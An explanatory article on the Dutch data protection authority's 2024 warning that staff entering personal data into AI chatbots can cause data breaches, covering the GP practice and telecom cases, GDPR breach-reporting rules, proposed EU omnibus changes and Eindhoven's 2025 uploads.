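# Staff entering personal data into AI chatbots: the Dutch data protection authority's 2024 breach reports and warning

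## What did the Dutch regulator report in August 2024?

On 6 August 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, warned that employees who enter personal data into AI chatbots can cause a data breach at their organisation. AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, generate text in response to typed requests and uploaded files. The AP had recently received several reports of such breaches and described two. In one, an employee of a family doctor's practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot. In the other, an employee of a telecom company had entered a file that included customers' addresses.

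The statement is only about 400 words long, and nearly everything on the public record about the two cases comes from it. The law firm Alston & Bird and the trade news site PPC Land both date it 6 August. An English version on the Dutch site PONT Data&Privacy, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Caution* (2024), is dated 9 August, but that must be the day it was republished, because Curaçao Chronicle's *Privacy watchdog wants Dutch companies to make clear agreements on chatbot use* (2024) quoted the text on 8 August.

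### The regulator and the duty to report

The AP is the independent body that supervises how organisations in the Netherlands handle personal data. The main law it enforces is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, known in Dutch as the AVG. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a customer's address or a patient's diagnosis. Stricter rules apply to health information and other sensitive kinds of data, which the GDPR calls special category data.

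In 2024, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025), the AP fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards, and Netflix €4.75 million for telling customers too little about what it did with their data. The AP has also coordinated Dutch supervision of algorithms and AI since 2023. But its August warning is based on ordinary data protection law, not on the EU's AI Act, which had entered into force five days earlier.

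The GDPR's definition of a data breach, which Alston & Bird quote in their note on the warning, covers any breach of security that leads, by accident or through an unlawful act, to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to someone seeing or receiving the data without authorisation. No hacker has to be involved. The AP said in its statement that a breach involves access to personal data without permission or without anyone intending it. More than half of the 37,839 breaches that organisations reported to the AP in 2024 concerned letters, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026). An employee who pastes a patient's details into a chatbot is more like a colleague who posts a letter to the wrong house than a cybercriminal.

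An organisation that suffers a breach must in many cases report it to the AP, and sometimes also to the people whose data leaked. In 2021 the AP fined the travel site Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach too late. *Jaarverslag 2024* recounts the case because the closer supervision that followed ended only in early 2024.

When a breach report arrives, an AP inspector judges whether the organisation had thought about security beforehand and whether it is now handling the breach properly. The inspector may phone with questions or binding advice, and can also open a further investigation, which in serious cases can end in a fine. The AP says its inspectors also look across all the reports for trends and new problems, and alert the organisations at risk. The August 2024 statement seems to have come from this wider review. In it, the AP passed on something it had noticed in the reports it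 received, and announced no investigation of the two employers or of any chatbot company.

The AP may learn of this kind of breach almost only from the employer's own report. *Jaarverslag 2024* notes that privacy violations involving AI are often less visible than others and so do not reach the authority as complaints. A patient, for example, will usually not notice that their record has ended up in a chatbot. The annual report also notes that the AP had almost no capacity to start its own investigations. The AP could therefore describe only the incidents that employers had discovered and reported.

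### The two cases

The AP warned that most companies behind chatbots store everything users type or upload. The data then sit on a technology company's servers, often without the employee realising it, and neither the employee nor the patient or customer knows exactly what the company will do with them. By this reasoning, the harm occurs once a company with no right to the data can access them, even if the chatbot never repeats them to a stranger.

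In the first case, an employee of a GP practice entered patients' medical data into an AI chatbot. The AP said this went against the practice's agreements with its staff (*tegen de afspraken in*, in the Dutch text that the trade magazine Security Management printed), but it did not say whether those agreements dealt with chatbots in particular or patient data in general. It wrote that medical data are very sensitive and have extra legal protection for a reason, and that simply sharing them with a tech company is a "major violation" of the privacy of the people concerned.

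The AP described the telecom case in a single sentence, saying that an employee had entered a file of customer data into an AI chatbot and that the company had reported it. The file contained "addresses among other things" (*onder meer adressen*), but the AP did not say what else. Unlike in the GP practice case, the AP did not say that the employee broke the employer's rules. It probably assumed so, because it listed the incident among the data breaches, and in the same statement it described chatbot use that an employer's policy allows as often unlawful but not a data breach.

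The AP explained that many people use digital assistants at work, for example to answer customers' questions or to summarise large files (*dossiers*, a word Dutch speakers use for case files and patient records). It acknowledged that this can save time and spare employees some of their less enjoyable tasks. Personal data are hard to avoid in this kind of work. A chatbot cannot summarise a record it has not received, and removing names and other identifying details first would take up much of the time the employee hoped to save. Nothing in the statement suggests that either employee meant harm.

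The AP gave the two tasks as examples of what people in general do with chatbots at work. It did not say what either employee was trying to do, including whether the GP employee was summarizing a long patient record or the telecom employee was drafting replies to customers.

The AP named neither organisation. It did not identify the chatbot in either case, or say whether the employee had used a free personal account or a paid business one, which can affect what the provider keeps. The AP did point out that an organisation can arrange for a provider not to store the data. It did not say how many patients or customers were involved, give any dates, or explain how the employers found out and whether they told the people concerned. It mentioned no harm or sanction.

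It is unclear what the AP did about the two reports. The AP uses fines sparingly. *Jaarverslag 2024* describes them as the most visible part of its work but says that it far more often chooses other measures, including more than 2,000 conversations that year to promote compliance, mediate or explain the rules. An inspector could have settled both cases by phone without any public record. The AP may also have taken the matter further, or done nothing beyond reading the reports. The employers' anonymity is easier to understand, because the statement was a general warning that used the two reports as examples and contained no ruling against either employer.

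### What the coverage added

Trade magazines, law firms and news sites picked up the warning within days, and most repeated it closely. The Dutch IT magazine Computable, for instance, reproduced both cases almost word for word. When several outlets give the same facts, those facts therefore still come from a single source, the AP. Some versions, however, have made the episode sound larger or more definite than the AP did.

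The AP wrote that it had "recently" received *meerdere meldingen*, several notifications, of such breaches. It gave no count, period or comparison with earlier reports. The law firm Pinsent Masons nevertheless described "an increase of reports", and PPC Land wrote of an "increasing number" of breaches. An increase is likely, because ChatGPT had been public only since November 2022 and almost any number of such reports would be a rise on the years before it. But the AP did not claim one, and "several" is a very small share of nearly 38,000 reports in a year. The AP's statement supports the claim that such breaches were happening and that employers were reporting some of them, but not any claim about how fast they were growing.

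Pinsent Masons also added, in a passage that begins by citing the AP, that many businesses had no policy on these tools yet. That may well have been true in 2024, but it isn't in the AP's statement. The AP complained that employees often used chatbots on their own initiative and against what they had agreed with their employer. An office with no rules has a different problem from one whose staff ignore them, as happened at the GP practice.

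Other outlets made smaller errors. The Curaçao Chronicle wrote that "employers" had shared the data, where the AP had said employees, and it left out the telecom case. PPC Land wrote that the employees had exposed the data "inadvertently". The AP said only that people often do not realise that the provider stores what they enter. The GP employee may not have known where the data would end up, but entering them into the chatbot still broke the practice's rules.

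DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024), an English-language news report, adds details to the AP's account. It describes the GP employee as "a family doctor's assistant", where the AP had written only *medewerker* (member of staff), and the chatbot as "a ChatGPT-based programme". It also reports, citing the AP, that the tech company stored the patients' information on its servers and potentially used it to train its software.

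None of these details appears in the AP's statement. The AP mentioned ChatGPT and Copilot once, as examples of assistants that people use at work, and linked neither of them to a case. Its remark about storage was about most chatbot companies, whereas DutchNews.nl reports that these particular patients' data were stored. The AP wrote nothing about training, and said only that the person who enters the data does not know what the company will do with them.

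The extra details could still be right. DutchNews.nl cites an interview that an AP spokeswoman gave to the public broadcaster NOS, and she may have given more detail there than the written statement does. It is just as possible that a journalist used "ChatGPT" to mean any AI chatbot, as many people did in 2024. "ChatGPT-based" could also mean either ChatGPT itself or another company's product built on OpenAI's technology. If it was another company's product, the patients' data might have passed through two companies. So far, only press reports support the details about the assistant's job, the link to ChatGPT and the possible use of the data for training.

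The telecom "database" in the same article is probably just a translation of the AP's word *bestand*, which can mean a computer file but also appears in compounds such as *klantenbestand*, a customer database. The AP's wording would fit either a spreadsheet with a few dozen rows or an export of the whole customer base.

According to DutchNews.nl's English account, the spokeswoman told NOS that people must be able to trust that their medical information is safe, and that once it is in the system "you no longer have control of it". She explained the AP's concern more plainly than the written statement does, but added no facts about either case.

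## When does entering personal data into a chatbot count as a data breach?

The AP considers it a data breach when an employee enters personal data into a chatbot in violation of agreements with the employer. If the employer's policy allows this use, it is not a data breach, even though the data reach the same company in the same way. The AP adds that such use is often still illegal.

### Where the data go

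When an employee pastes text or uploads a file into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the data goes to the provider's servers, where the software generates an answer. The AP warned that most providers then store the data. Leiden University's *Be aware of the risks of using chatbots like ChatGPT* (2024), a notice for the university's staff, says that people who work for the provider can view and analyse what users enter, and that the provider can use it to train the chatbot. OpenAI used what users entered to train ChatGPT, according to the Landsadvocaat's *Gebruik generatieve AI-tools* (2023), a legal opinion by the law firm that acts for the Dutch state.

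Stored data can also leak from the provider. In 2023, Dutch members of parliament asked about a leak of conversations and payment details from ChatGPT. The government replied that the AP had received no report of such a leak.

Once an employee has sent the text, the chatbot's provider has the personal data, even if it deletes them soon afterwards. It is much less certain that the chatbot will ever repeat the data to a stranger. That would require the provider to use the conversation for training, the model to retain the details, and another user to type something that makes the chatbot reproduce them. Leiden University wrote only that it could not rule this out.

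The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data protection authorities work together, has also avoided a general answer on whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. Its *Advies 28/2024 over bepaalde aspecten van gegevensbescherming* (2024) concludes that authorities must judge this case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is no significant chance that someone could extract the data from it or receive them in an answer, on purpose or by accident. A model could therefore retain a patient's details, but nobody can assume that it does. An employee who thinks only of this risk may feel safe after switching off training, but the provider still receives everything they type.

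What the provider may do with the data depends heavily on the type of account. The law firm CMS warned in 2026 that providers of consumer tools may be free to use whatever people enter. It wrote that business products typically keep a customer's data in a separate environment and do not train on them. An "enterprise" label does not guarantee these protections, and CMS advises customers to check whether the promises about storage and training are in the contract or only in a policy that the provider can change on its own. The Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, which uses a business version of ChatGPT, states that OpenAI's staff have no access to the content. Because ICTRecht is a customer, an employer would need to see the same promise from OpenAI.

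Some providers' terms have given them very broad rights. The Landsadvocaat quoted the July 2023 terms of the image generator Midjourney, under which users granted the company a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence to reproduce and distribute their prompts. OpenAI's terms at the time made users responsible for ensuring that their content did not break the law. An employee who accepts such terms on a personal account may be granting rights in their employer's documents that they have no authority to grant.

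Deleting the data can also be difficult. A provider can erase a stored conversation, but the Landsadvocaat pointed out that data may be so interwoven with a trained model that the provider cannot always remove them without affecting the model. Users may be able to prevent their data from being used for training, and in April 2023 the Italian data protection authority told OpenAI to give users in Italy an easy way to object to this use. This does little for a patient whose details someone else has entered, because the patient doesn't know they were entered.

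### What the GDPR counts as a breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a data breach as "a breach of security" that leads to one of several results. The relevant one here is "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data".

The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) classify an unauthorised or accidental disclosure of personal data as a "confidentiality breach". The data only have to reach a recipient who is not authorised to have them, so the AP would not have to show that anyone at the chatbot company had read them.

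The GP practice's case easily fits this definition. The practice's agreements with its staff were a security measure, which failed when the employee ignored them and gave a chatbot provider data that the practice had not agreed to share. The case would count even if the employee meant well, because the definition also covers accidents.

The telecom case also fits if the company had not allowed its employee to upload the customer file. It presumably had not, since otherwise it would have had little reason to report the incident.

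The AP's approach follows from its description of a breach as access to personal data "without permission or intent". An employer that has made chatbots part of its policy has given permission, and it intends the provider to receive the data. This approach makes some sense, because the breach rules are for organisations that have lost control of data and need to find out what happened and limit the damage. An employer that knowingly gives data to a chatbot company has made a decision, and if that decision is illegal, other parts of the GDPR deal with it. Similarly, a shop that sells its customer list to an advertiser may be breaking the law, but few people would call that a data breach.

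### Why permitted use is often unlawful

The AP's statement said that chatbot use that an employer allows is "often not legally permitted", but did not explain why. The explanation starts with Article 6 of the GDPR, which requires the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, called the controller, to have one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a legal obligation. An employer that lets staff enter customers' data into a chatbot is normally the controller for that step.

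In 2023 the Dutch interior ministry asked the Landsadvocaat, the state's lawyers, whether central government could legally use online generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, which produce text or images. The lawyers assumed that civil servants would use these tools for office tasks such as looking up information and improving their own drafts. In an opinion dated 10 October 2023, they found nothing in the GDPR that rules out generative AI as such, but concluded that in most cases staff would have no legal basis for entering personal data.

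The most promising legal basis for office work was "legitimate interests", which has a three-step test. The state would need a legitimate interest, such as higher productivity, and would have to show that entering the personal data was necessary to achieve it. The interests of the people concerned must also not outweigh the state's. The lawyers thought the state could argue the first two steps, but that the third was harder. They doubted that citizens expected civil servants to put their data into a publicly available chatbot, and noted that people often had little chance to exercise their rights over data in such systems. They did not rule out this basis, provided that the supplier had taken enough protective measures and the government told citizens what it was doing. For tasks that the law assigns to government, they expected a legal basis only in exceptional cases.

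The lawyers predicted that citizens' expectations would soon change because people were taking up ChatGPT so quickly. The part of the argument based on those expectations is probably weaker now than in 2023. Still, a patient may know that people use ChatGPT at work without expecting their own GP's staff to paste their file into it.

Health data are also subject to Article 9, which bans their use unless an exception applies. The Landsadvocaat thought that civil servants using online chatbots would usually not have one. A GP practice is in a better position because one exception covers data necessary for medical care. But the practice would have to argue that the chatbot was necessary for that care, which is difficult if the employee could have summarised the file themselves.

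The employer also needs the right contract. A company that handles personal data only on the employer's behalf and instructions is a processor, and Article 28 requires a contract that binds it to those instructions. When an employee uses a personal account, the employer has no contract with the provider. Even with a contract, the provider is not a processor when it uses the data for its own purposes. The Landsadvocaat considered the developer a controller in its own right for the data it uses to maintain its model. The employer then has to justify giving the data to another organisation for that organisation's purposes.

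Many chatbot providers are outside the EU, so the rules on international data transfers apply. In its 2025 warning about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, the AP said that such transfers are allowed only under strict conditions, according to Security Management's *Privacywaakhond AP waarschuwt voor chatbot DeepSeek*. There must be enough safeguards for people to keep control of their data and know what happens to it. The AP fined Uber for breaking these rules.

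A GP practice must also respect medical confidentiality, which Dutch law imposes separately from the GDPR. In principle, a doctor may not share a patient's information with outsiders without the patient's consent, even if doing so would meet the GDPR's requirements.

The AP had taken a firm position on much of this before its 2024 warning. The interior ministry had drafted a position that would "discourage" online generative AI in central government for the time being, unless providers met the legal requirements. The AP replied on 11 October 2023, a day after the date of the lawyers' opinion. In its letter, *Concept-standpunt gebruik online generatieve AI Rijksoverheid* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023), it warned that nothing stops users from entering personal data and that there is little insight into what happens to the data afterwards. It found "discourage" too weak, because government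 bodies could read it as leaving them a choice. It advised a binding rule prohibiting online generative AI unless everyone involved properly meets the GDPR's accountability requirement, meaning they can demonstrate that they comply with the law.

The AP wanted the rule to cover pilots and experiments too. It also asked why the ministry had limited its position to central government when the same concerns applied elsewhere, such as in local authorities. The letter was advice to one ministry and did not bind private employers, but the AP's reasoning about personal data would apply equally to a telecom company.

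The Dutch government told parliament that it had consulted the state's lawyers and the AP for its provisional position. In a later position for the whole public sector, it wrote that it was examining which promising experiments it could scale up and was working on better agreements with suppliers. By then it seems to have viewed contracts as one way to make generative AI usable.

### Where the distinction becomes difficult

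The AP described cases where employees break their employer's rules and cases where the employer's policy allows chatbots. Many employers probably had no rule on chatbots in 2024, and neither the AP nor the EDPB appears to have published an answer on whether entering personal data counts as a breach in that situation.

Entering personal data into a chatbot is probably still a breach when the employer has no policy on chatbots. It would be odd if an employer could avoid having a breach by neglecting to write one. An employer that has never considered chatbots has not authorised a chatbot company to receive its customers' data, and it may well have general rules that already forbid the disclosure, such as a confidentiality clause in the employment contract. Having no rule can also be a security failure in itself, because the GDPR requires controllers to take organisational as well as technical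 measures to protect data, as the EDPB stresses in its guidelines.

If managers knew that staff were using a chatbot for customers' files and let them carry on, their silence could amount to permission. It would then be hard to say whether the employer had suffered a data breach or had in effect adopted an unlawful policy.

A more basic objection is that whether the AP treats a disclosure as a breach depends on the employer's own policy. If staff at two GP practices enter the same patient file into the same chatbot and only the first practice forbids this, only the first has a breach, which it may have to report to the AP and the patient. The patient is no better protected at the second practice, but it has no breach to report, so the AP is less likely to hear about it. The GDPR still generally requires the second practice to tell people how it uses their data, but a practice that overlooked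 the need for a legal basis may overlook this as well.

A permissive policy is still a poor way for an employer to avoid liability. The maximum fine for using personal data without a legal basis is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, twice the maximum for failing to report a breach. The policy would also be written evidence against the employer.

The EDPB's guidelines give some support to both a broad and a narrow reading. They say that "unauthorised or unlawful processing" includes disclosure to unauthorised recipients "or any other form of processing which violates the GDPR". Read on its own, this could make every unlawful use of a chatbot a breach, whatever the employer's policy. But the guidelines add directly afterwards that a breach is a type of security incident, and Article 4(12) itself begins with a breach of security. If every violation of the GDPR counted,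 an organisation that kept old records for too long would have to treat that as a data breach too. The AP's narrower reading therefore seems closer to the text. Its weak point is that Article 4(12) refers to "unauthorised" disclosure without specifying whose authorisation counts, so one could argue that an employer cannot authorise a disclosure that the law forbids it to make.

The AP's approach may also be too broad. An employer might have a business contract under which the provider stores nothing, and still forbid staff to enter medical data. An employee who ignores that rule has caused a breach under the AP's wording, even though the data went to a company that the employer already trusts with other data. The risk to the patient would be far smaller than with a free account, but the AP does not distinguish between the two in its short statement.

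A Dutch court has since considered a related question that did not involve an employer's policy. Criminal investigators found that a suspect had used ChatGPT to draft a message to his lawyer. Communications with a lawyer are normally privileged, meaning the authorities may not use them. On 12 June 2026 an examining magistrate at the Rotterdam District Court held that the ChatGPT conversations had lost this protection, and the prosecution received them. According to CMS, the magistrate reasoned that OpenAI stores what users enter and may use it for purposes such as training, so entering information into ChatGPT "can be regarded as disclosing such information".

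The magistrate's reasoning, like the AP's warning, starts from the fact that the provider holds the data. It supports the view that typing something into a chatbot discloses it to a third party, even if no human ever reads it. But the ruling is about privilege, not the GDPR, and the suspect was free to disclose his own instructions to anyone, so it does not help determine when a disclosure is "unauthorised". It is also a first-instance decision. CMS notes that another judge could decide differently, but thinks the ruling may well survive an appeal.

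## What should employers do before and after such a breach?

In its August 2024 statement, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) told organisations to make clear agreements with their staff about AI chatbots. An employer should decide whether staff may use chatbots and, if so, which data they may enter. It could also get the provider to agree not to store what staff enter. If an employee breaks the agreed rules and leaks personal data, the employer must in many cases report the leak to the AP and to the people whose data leaked.

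### What the advice prevents

A clear decision on whether staff may use chatbots helps employees who don't know there is a problem, but it does much less about those who ignore the rule or forget it. The GP practice had agreements with its staff, and an employee entered patients' medical data anyway. Pinsent Masons advises employers to include AI examples in their breach policies and training. This could help with forgetting, because someone who knows not to disclose patient data may not think of asking a chatbot for a summary as disclosure.

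Telling staff which data they may enter is meant to prevent a different mistake, in which an employee who is allowed to use a chatbot to polish letters also gives it a customer file. This only works if staff can recognise personal data, which can be difficult. For example, deleting a patient's name is not enough if their age, village and rare diagnosis still identify them. Employers can also block chatbot websites or file uploads on work computers, although the AP's statement does not mention this. They cannot easily do the same on employees' own phones.

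If the provider stores nothing, the data cannot leak from its servers later or end up in a training set. But the provider still receives the data, and the employer still needs a legal basis for sending them. The arrangement also covers only the accounts in the contract, so it would not have protected the patient data if the GP employee used a free personal account.

Reporting a breach comes too late to prevent the disclosure, but it can limit the harm. An employer can only report a breach it knows about, and the employee responsible may be the only person who knows. If an employer threatens to dismiss anyone who breaks the rule, it will probably hear about fewer breaches. Employers may well protect patients better by promising leniency to staff who quickly admit a breach than by making the rule stricter.

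### When to report, and to whom

Article 33 of the GDPR gives the employer 72 hours, where feasible, to report a breach to the AP. The period starts when the employer becomes aware of the breach, even if the employee entered the data earlier. Under the EDPB's breach guidelines, an employer is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The guidelines allow a short investigation first, but an employer cannot postpone the deadline by not investigating.

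When the breach involves a chatbot, the employer investigates mostly by asking the employee what they entered, into which service and through what kind of account. The employer should then write down what the conversation contained, because it may not be able to tell whose data leaked once the conversation is gone. After that, it should delete the conversation and ask the provider to erase its copy.

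The employer must then judge the risk to the people concerned. It has to report the breach unless a risk to them is unlikely, so it should report if in doubt. The report describes the breach, the approximate number of people and records involved, the likely consequences and what the employer has done about them. If the employer does not know all this within 72 hours, it can report what it knows and add the rest later. If it first reports the breach after 72 hours, it must explain why.

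Article 34 has a higher threshold for telling the people affected. The employer must tell them, in plain language and without undue delay, when the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. The employer is exempt if it has since taken measures that make the high risk unlikely. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. If the employer decides not to tell people, the AP can order it to.

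The employer must keep an internal record of every breach, even those too minor to report. The record must include the facts, the effects and the measures the employer took. The AP can ask to see it, so the record is also the place for the employer to explain why it did not report a breach.

### The two cases under these rules

The AP published too little about the GP practice and the telecom company to show how these tests came out, but readers can work through them by making some assumptions.

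If the GP practice's manager learned of the breach at 10 a.m. on a Monday, the practice had until 10 a.m. on Thursday to report it. Suppose the records identified the patients, the employee used a personal account and the provider stored the text. A risk to the patients would then be hard to rule out, so the practice would have had to report the breach, as it did.

It probably had to tell the patients too. The GDPR's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, list the loss of confidentiality of data protected by professional secrecy among the harms a breach can cause. That harm occurs as soon as an outsider has the record, and a patient cannot change their medical history as they could a password. Under the EDPB's guidelines, employers should also consider damage likely when a breach involves health data.

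The breach is arguably less dangerous than a theft by criminals who might blackmail people, because the recipient was a company that presumably had no interest in these patients, and perhaps nobody there read the text. The EDPB accepts that a trustworthy recipient can reduce the risk, for example a supplier that the employer knows well and can rely on to delete the data. A provider with a business contract that rules out storage might qualify. A consumer service that has no relationship with the practice would be much less likely to qualify, because the practice could not check what happened to the data.

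If the telecom company's file had held only names and addresses, the risk to most customers would seem low. Neighbours, delivery firms and webshops already know many people's addresses, and a chatbot provider is unlikely to use them to seek anyone out. The company might not have had to tell most customers under Article 34. The risk could still be serious for a few, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner. The AP did not specify what else the file contained. If it included bank details, copies of identity documents or call records, the case for telling customers would be much stronger. The breach would also be more serious if the file covered more customers.

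The telecom company may also have faced a stricter deadline. A 2013 EU regulation requires providers of public phone and internet services to report personal data breaches within 24 hours of detecting them, where feasible. Unlike the GDPR, it makes no exception for breaches unlikely to cause a risk, so if this company was such a provider, its report does not show that it considered the incident serious. Providers must also tell customers if a breach is likely to adversely affect their data or privacy, which is a lower threshold than the GDPR's high risk.

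### Would the digital omnibus change this?

The European Commission published two "digital omnibus" proposals on 19 November 2025, one to amend the AI Act and the other to amend the GDPR and other data laws, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*. The data proposal would extend the deadline for reporting a breach from 72 to 96 hours. Employers must currently report a breach unless it is unlikely to result in a risk, but under the proposal they would have to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk, as LexBlog (2025) explains. The threshold for telling the AP would then match the one for telling the people affected, according to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*.

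Member states' drafts have differed on the deadline. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents their governments, seems to have restored the 72-hour deadline. The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), returned to 96 hours. Both drafts kept the high-risk threshold. The governments kept negotiating over the summer and agreed their position on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

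As of December 2026, the data proposal is still not law, so employers should work with the current 72-hour deadline and threshold for reporting breaches. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which should happen in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. In March 2026, EU leaders called for agreement on all the omnibus packages before the end of the year, but that now looks out of reach for this one.

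In most chatbot cases, the higher threshold would matter much more than the extra day. The GP practice would probably still have to report, but an employer that leaked only ordinary addresses probably would not. The telecom company might not have to report either, because the May draft would also delete the article on which the separate telecom rule is based. The AP could then have received a report of only one of its two published examples.

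If the threshold for reporting breaches were higher, the AP would see the worst cases but might miss a new habit that had so far caused only minor breaches. Employers would still keep internal records under the June draft, and the AP could ask for them, but it would first need a reason to ask.

The change would also give some employers a reason not to report breaches to the AP. At present, an employer can report a breach while arguing that the risk is too low to tell patients, and an inspector can disagree. If both duties depended on high risk, an employer that wanted to avoid telling patients would have to conclude that it need not tell the AP either, and nobody outside the organisation would check that conclusion.

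The argument for a higher threshold is that fewer minor reports would leave inspectors more time for serious ones. According to slides titled *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, both support the new threshold and deadline, even though authorities would receive fewer reports.

Much would depend on how employers interpret "high risk". Under the June draft, the EDPB would draw up and publish lists of circumstances that are and are not likely to create a high risk. If the list of high-risk cases included entering patient data into a consumer chatbot, the GP practice's duty would be clear. The Council also wants employers to report through a national entry point instead of the single EU one the Commission proposed, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus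 negotiating stance*.

### Training and later guidance

From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act also required organisations that use AI systems to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. For an office that uses chatbots, this would include knowing what happens to the text employees enter.

The Commission's AI omnibus proposed replacing this duty with one for the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy. The Council adopted the omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and it has been in force since July, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). The adopted law may differ from the proposal, so employers should check the current wording of Article 4 before they drop or redesign their training.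 They have good reason to train staff anyway, because the GDPR separately requires organisational measures to keep personal data secure.

The literacy duty also fitted cases like the GP practice's rather badly. It covered staff who use AI on the organisation's behalf, which arguably excludes an employee who uses a chatbot against the rules. An employer that banned chatbots could therefore have concluded that it had nobody to train, even though its staff especially needed to understand the reason for the ban.

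The AP has since worked with the Dutch consumer and competition regulator (ACM) on guidelines for responsible chatbots in customer service and public communication. ACM (2026) asked the public for views by 17 May, and the two regulators expected to finish the guidelines in the autumn of 2026. The guidelines may help a telecom company that wants a chatbot on its website, but they are not about what its own employees may paste into ChatGPT.

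### A ban or an approved tool?

The AP's 2024 statement let employers decide whether to allow chatbots. This was milder than the binding ban the AP had recommended for government bodies a year earlier.

A ban is easy to explain and costs little. It also makes clear that an employee who enters personal data has caused a breach, which the employer must assess and record. But employees still have the work that made the chatbot attractive. An employee with forty pages to summarise before the next appointment may use a chatbot on their own phone. The employer then has no contract with the provider and no log of what was entered, and the employee has a reason to keep quiet. In June 2026 the EDPS warned about this "shadow AI", the use by staff of AI tools their employer has not approved.

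With an approved tool, the employer can choose the provider, negotiate terms on data storage and model training, and perhaps keep logs that show when something goes wrong. Staff also have less reason to use other chatbots if the approved one is good enough. If it is poor, they may keep using their personal accounts while the employer pays for a licence.

However, approving a chatbot does not supply a legal basis for the personal data that staff enter. Approval may also lead staff to enter more of it than they would under a ban, because they reasonably assume that they can use an official tool for their ordinary work. At a GP practice, that work involves a lot of medical data. If the practice never checked whether entering this data was legal, it has replaced occasional breaches with routine violations of the law.

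The data omnibus might make it easier to find a legal basis. According to Cornelißen, the Council's position would let organisations rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop or operate an AI system. Whether an employee who pastes a customer file into a chatbot is "operating" an AI system is debatable, and the employer would still have to weigh the customers' interests. The proposal would do little for the GP practice, because the June draft's new exception for health and other sensitive data covers only "incidental and residual" processing. That excludes a patient record that someone deliberately enters to get a summary.

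For most offices, an approved tool with narrow rules seems better than a general ban, because staff who evade a ban give the data to providers the employer did not choose. The employer could first allow the tool only for text without personal data, then add other tasks once it has established a legal basis for each. The case for a ban is much stronger for medical records. A GP practice that has no suitable contract, or cannot show why it needs a chatbot to care for its patients, should keep their records out of chatbots. Its staff could still use an approved tool for other work, such as drafting a general leaflet about flu vaccination.

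## What has happened since the warning?

On 23 October 2025 the municipality of Eindhoven reported to the AP that its staff had uploaded files with personal data to public AI websites such as ChatGPT. This seems to have been an ordinary working habit there, whereas each of the two cases in the 2024 warning involved one employee. In December 2025 the AP told a newspaper that it had received dozens of AI-related breach notifications that year.

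### The Eindhoven uploads

City staff reportedly uploaded 2,368 files between 23 September and 23 October 2025. The files, mostly from social services, included youth care records, internal reports and CVs. These details come from *Privacy and LLMs*, a blog post by Lintermans that retells the city's announcement and its letter to the council. The post also advertises AI workshops, so Lintermans has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026), a note for the law firm Ploum, confirms that the city reported a breach because employees had uploaded personal data to public AI tools.

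Youth care records are among the most sensitive documents a Dutch municipality holds. Under the Youth Act, municipalities arrange help for children with psychological, behavioural or family problems, so a record can contain a child's diagnosis and details of how the parents behave at home. The figure of 2,368 is the number of files, not people. Unlike a CV, which is mostly about one person, a youth care record may name a whole family.

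The period had 23 working days, which makes about 100 files a day. The mix of documents makes it more likely that many people were using chatbots for their normal work than that one employee uploaded all the files in bulk. Westhoeve attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience, not malice.

The city discovered the files through an analysis, rather than from an employee's admission or a resident's complaint. It tightened its monitoring afterwards, which suggests that it could already see some of what staff sent to outside websites. It is unclear what prompted the analysis.

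The count starts on 23 September because the city could not determine how much staff had uploaded before then. It most likely no longer had the records. Many organisations keep internet traffic logs for only about 30 days, partly because the logs are themselves personal data about staff. The true total is probably much higher than 2,368, since ChatGPT had been public for almost three years and nothing suggests that the uploads began that day.

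The count also ends on the day the city notified the AP. If the city had only just found the uploads, it comfortably met the 72-hour deadline.

### Who the city told

Eindhoven notified the AP, informed the city council by letter and made a public announcement. It did not personally inform the people in the files. Lintermans says the city could not contact everyone affected because a gap in the records kept it from establishing what staff had uploaded before the 30 days.

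That is a good reason for not contacting people whose files staff uploaded before 23 September, but a weaker one for not contacting people in the files the city did find. The city recognised youth care records and CVs among these files, so it could presumably have identified at least some of the people in them. To contact them, someone would have had to open more than 2,000 documents and look up current addresses, and the city may have relied on the GDPR's exception for disproportionate effort. Still, parents cannot tell from the announcement whether their own child's youth care file went to an AI company.

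### What the city changed

Eindhoven blocked public AI websites, including ChatGPT, and allowed staff to use only Microsoft's Copilot within the municipality's secured environment. It also asked OpenAI to delete the uploaded files. The city acknowledged that AI had clear benefits and that employees had used it to improve their work, which may be why it kept one chatbot available.

OpenAI can delete the files it still has, but the city cannot give it a list of the files from before 23 September. If staff also used other companies' chatbots, the city would have to send each company a separate deletion request.

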